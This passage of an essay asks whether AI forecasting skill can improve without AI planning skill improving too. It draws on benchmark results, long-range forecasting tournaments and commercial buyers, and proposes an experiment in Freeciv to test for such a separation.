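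Planning can also improve faster than forecasting. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured both skills in a series of AI models. In the planning test, each model designed experiments on eight research tasks while a separate AI wrote the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the same result as the best human expert in less than half the computing time. This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results shows no such acceleration.

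The models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments on four of the tasks. Predicting that each score would match the previous one gave an error of 0.61 on the researchers' scale, and random variation alone accounts for at least 0.21. The models' error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year. The scales for planning and forecasting aren't comparable, but the results suggest that models learned to plan experiments more efficiently without improving as much at predicting results. That is the wrong order for anyone who wants checking to come first. The models also lagged behind experts at telling a real improvement from chance. The people with the strongest runs began by measuring how much results varied between identical experiments, which Fable 5.1, one of the best models, rarely did.

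### When the answer takes decades

Defenders of the checking-first strategy can reply that AI experiments are the wrong example. The experiments that Wang and colleagues collected took an average of 65 hours on one specialised chip, so a developer can gather thousands of results in a year. A forecast of flooding over 25 years won't produce its first result until 2051. Finnveden argues in his article for Forethought that understanding the world gets worse feedback than building things. For example, it is easier to tell whether someone has built a powerful technology than whether someone has correctly forecast that releasing it will cause a catastrophe. If he is right, developers could work on long-range and policy forecasts, which decision-makers most need, without creating much of a training signal for planners.

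There is some evidence that long-term forecasts are slow to check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast long-term dangers to humanity. Three years later it could assess their accuracy on 38 near-term questions, according to its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that ForecastBench results also come mostly from the benchmark's shortest-range questions. The Metaculus Cup covers only about four months ahead.

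The reply makes a good point about training, but people could still use a long-range forecaster to select plans. If a system learned from short-range questions and its skill carried over to 25-year ones, the city could run it on 5,000 flood plans the same afternoon.

The slow feedback also makes the forecasts hard to improve or trust. When Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system whether Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040, it gave a 7% chance. Nobody can score that forecast for 14 years, and even then a single outcome would reveal little about the system's accuracy. Researchers would need roughly a hundred independent questions to tell whether events the system gives a 7% chance happen 7% or 14% of the time.

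They could instead trust the system because of its short-range record, but such records don't always carry over to new subjects. Human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, during the year. Some experts attribute these misses to one run of correlated bad luck. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past, works badly for AI. If the second group is right, AI forecasters may be least reliable about AI progress, the subject AI safety researchers most want to ask about.

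The defenders are right only that the subject of the forecasts matters. A forecaster that helps a council choose a better flood plan is doing what its supporters want, even if this counts as planning. Supporters have more reason to worry about a forecaster that speeds up AI research or predicts how people will react to attempts to manipulate them. Funders could therefore favour questions about policy over questions about training runs, but a general model that improves at one may well improve at the other.

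One of Preseen's founders says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts. The startup Mantic already supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation and has worked for the British government. Such customers are less likely to pay for forecasts that look decades ahead, because no company can show them a track record for those.

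### What evidence would show a separation

Researchers could train one copy of a model on resolved questions about events that nobody involved controls, and another for the same amount of time on unrelated material. They would then put both copies through four tests:

| Test | Result if forecasting improved without planning |
|---|---|
| Forecast new events that the model can't influence | The forecasting copy has a lower Brier score |
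| Forecast the effect of one change in a reloaded game | The two copies are equally accurate |
| Choose among plans that another model wrote | The two copies choose equally good plans |
| Write and carry out a plan unaided | The two copies do equally well |

Freeciv would suit this because researchers can observe what each plan leads to. As with the copies trained to judge, researchers should repeat the last test after both copies have practiced planning briefly.

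*TasteVal* can't show whether better forecasting leads to better planning, because the newer models it tested differ from the older ones in almost every way. Wang and colleagues came closer by holding the candidate ideas fixed, and they found that choices improved along with forecasts. This is to be expected when the forecasts are about the effects of actions, since a system that gets better at predicting what each plan would cause will usually get better at choosing between plans, unless its errors remain concentrated among the plans that look best. An experiment could therefore show forecasting improving without planning if the forecasts were about elections or oil prices, but it is unlikely to show this for the forecasts that the council needs.
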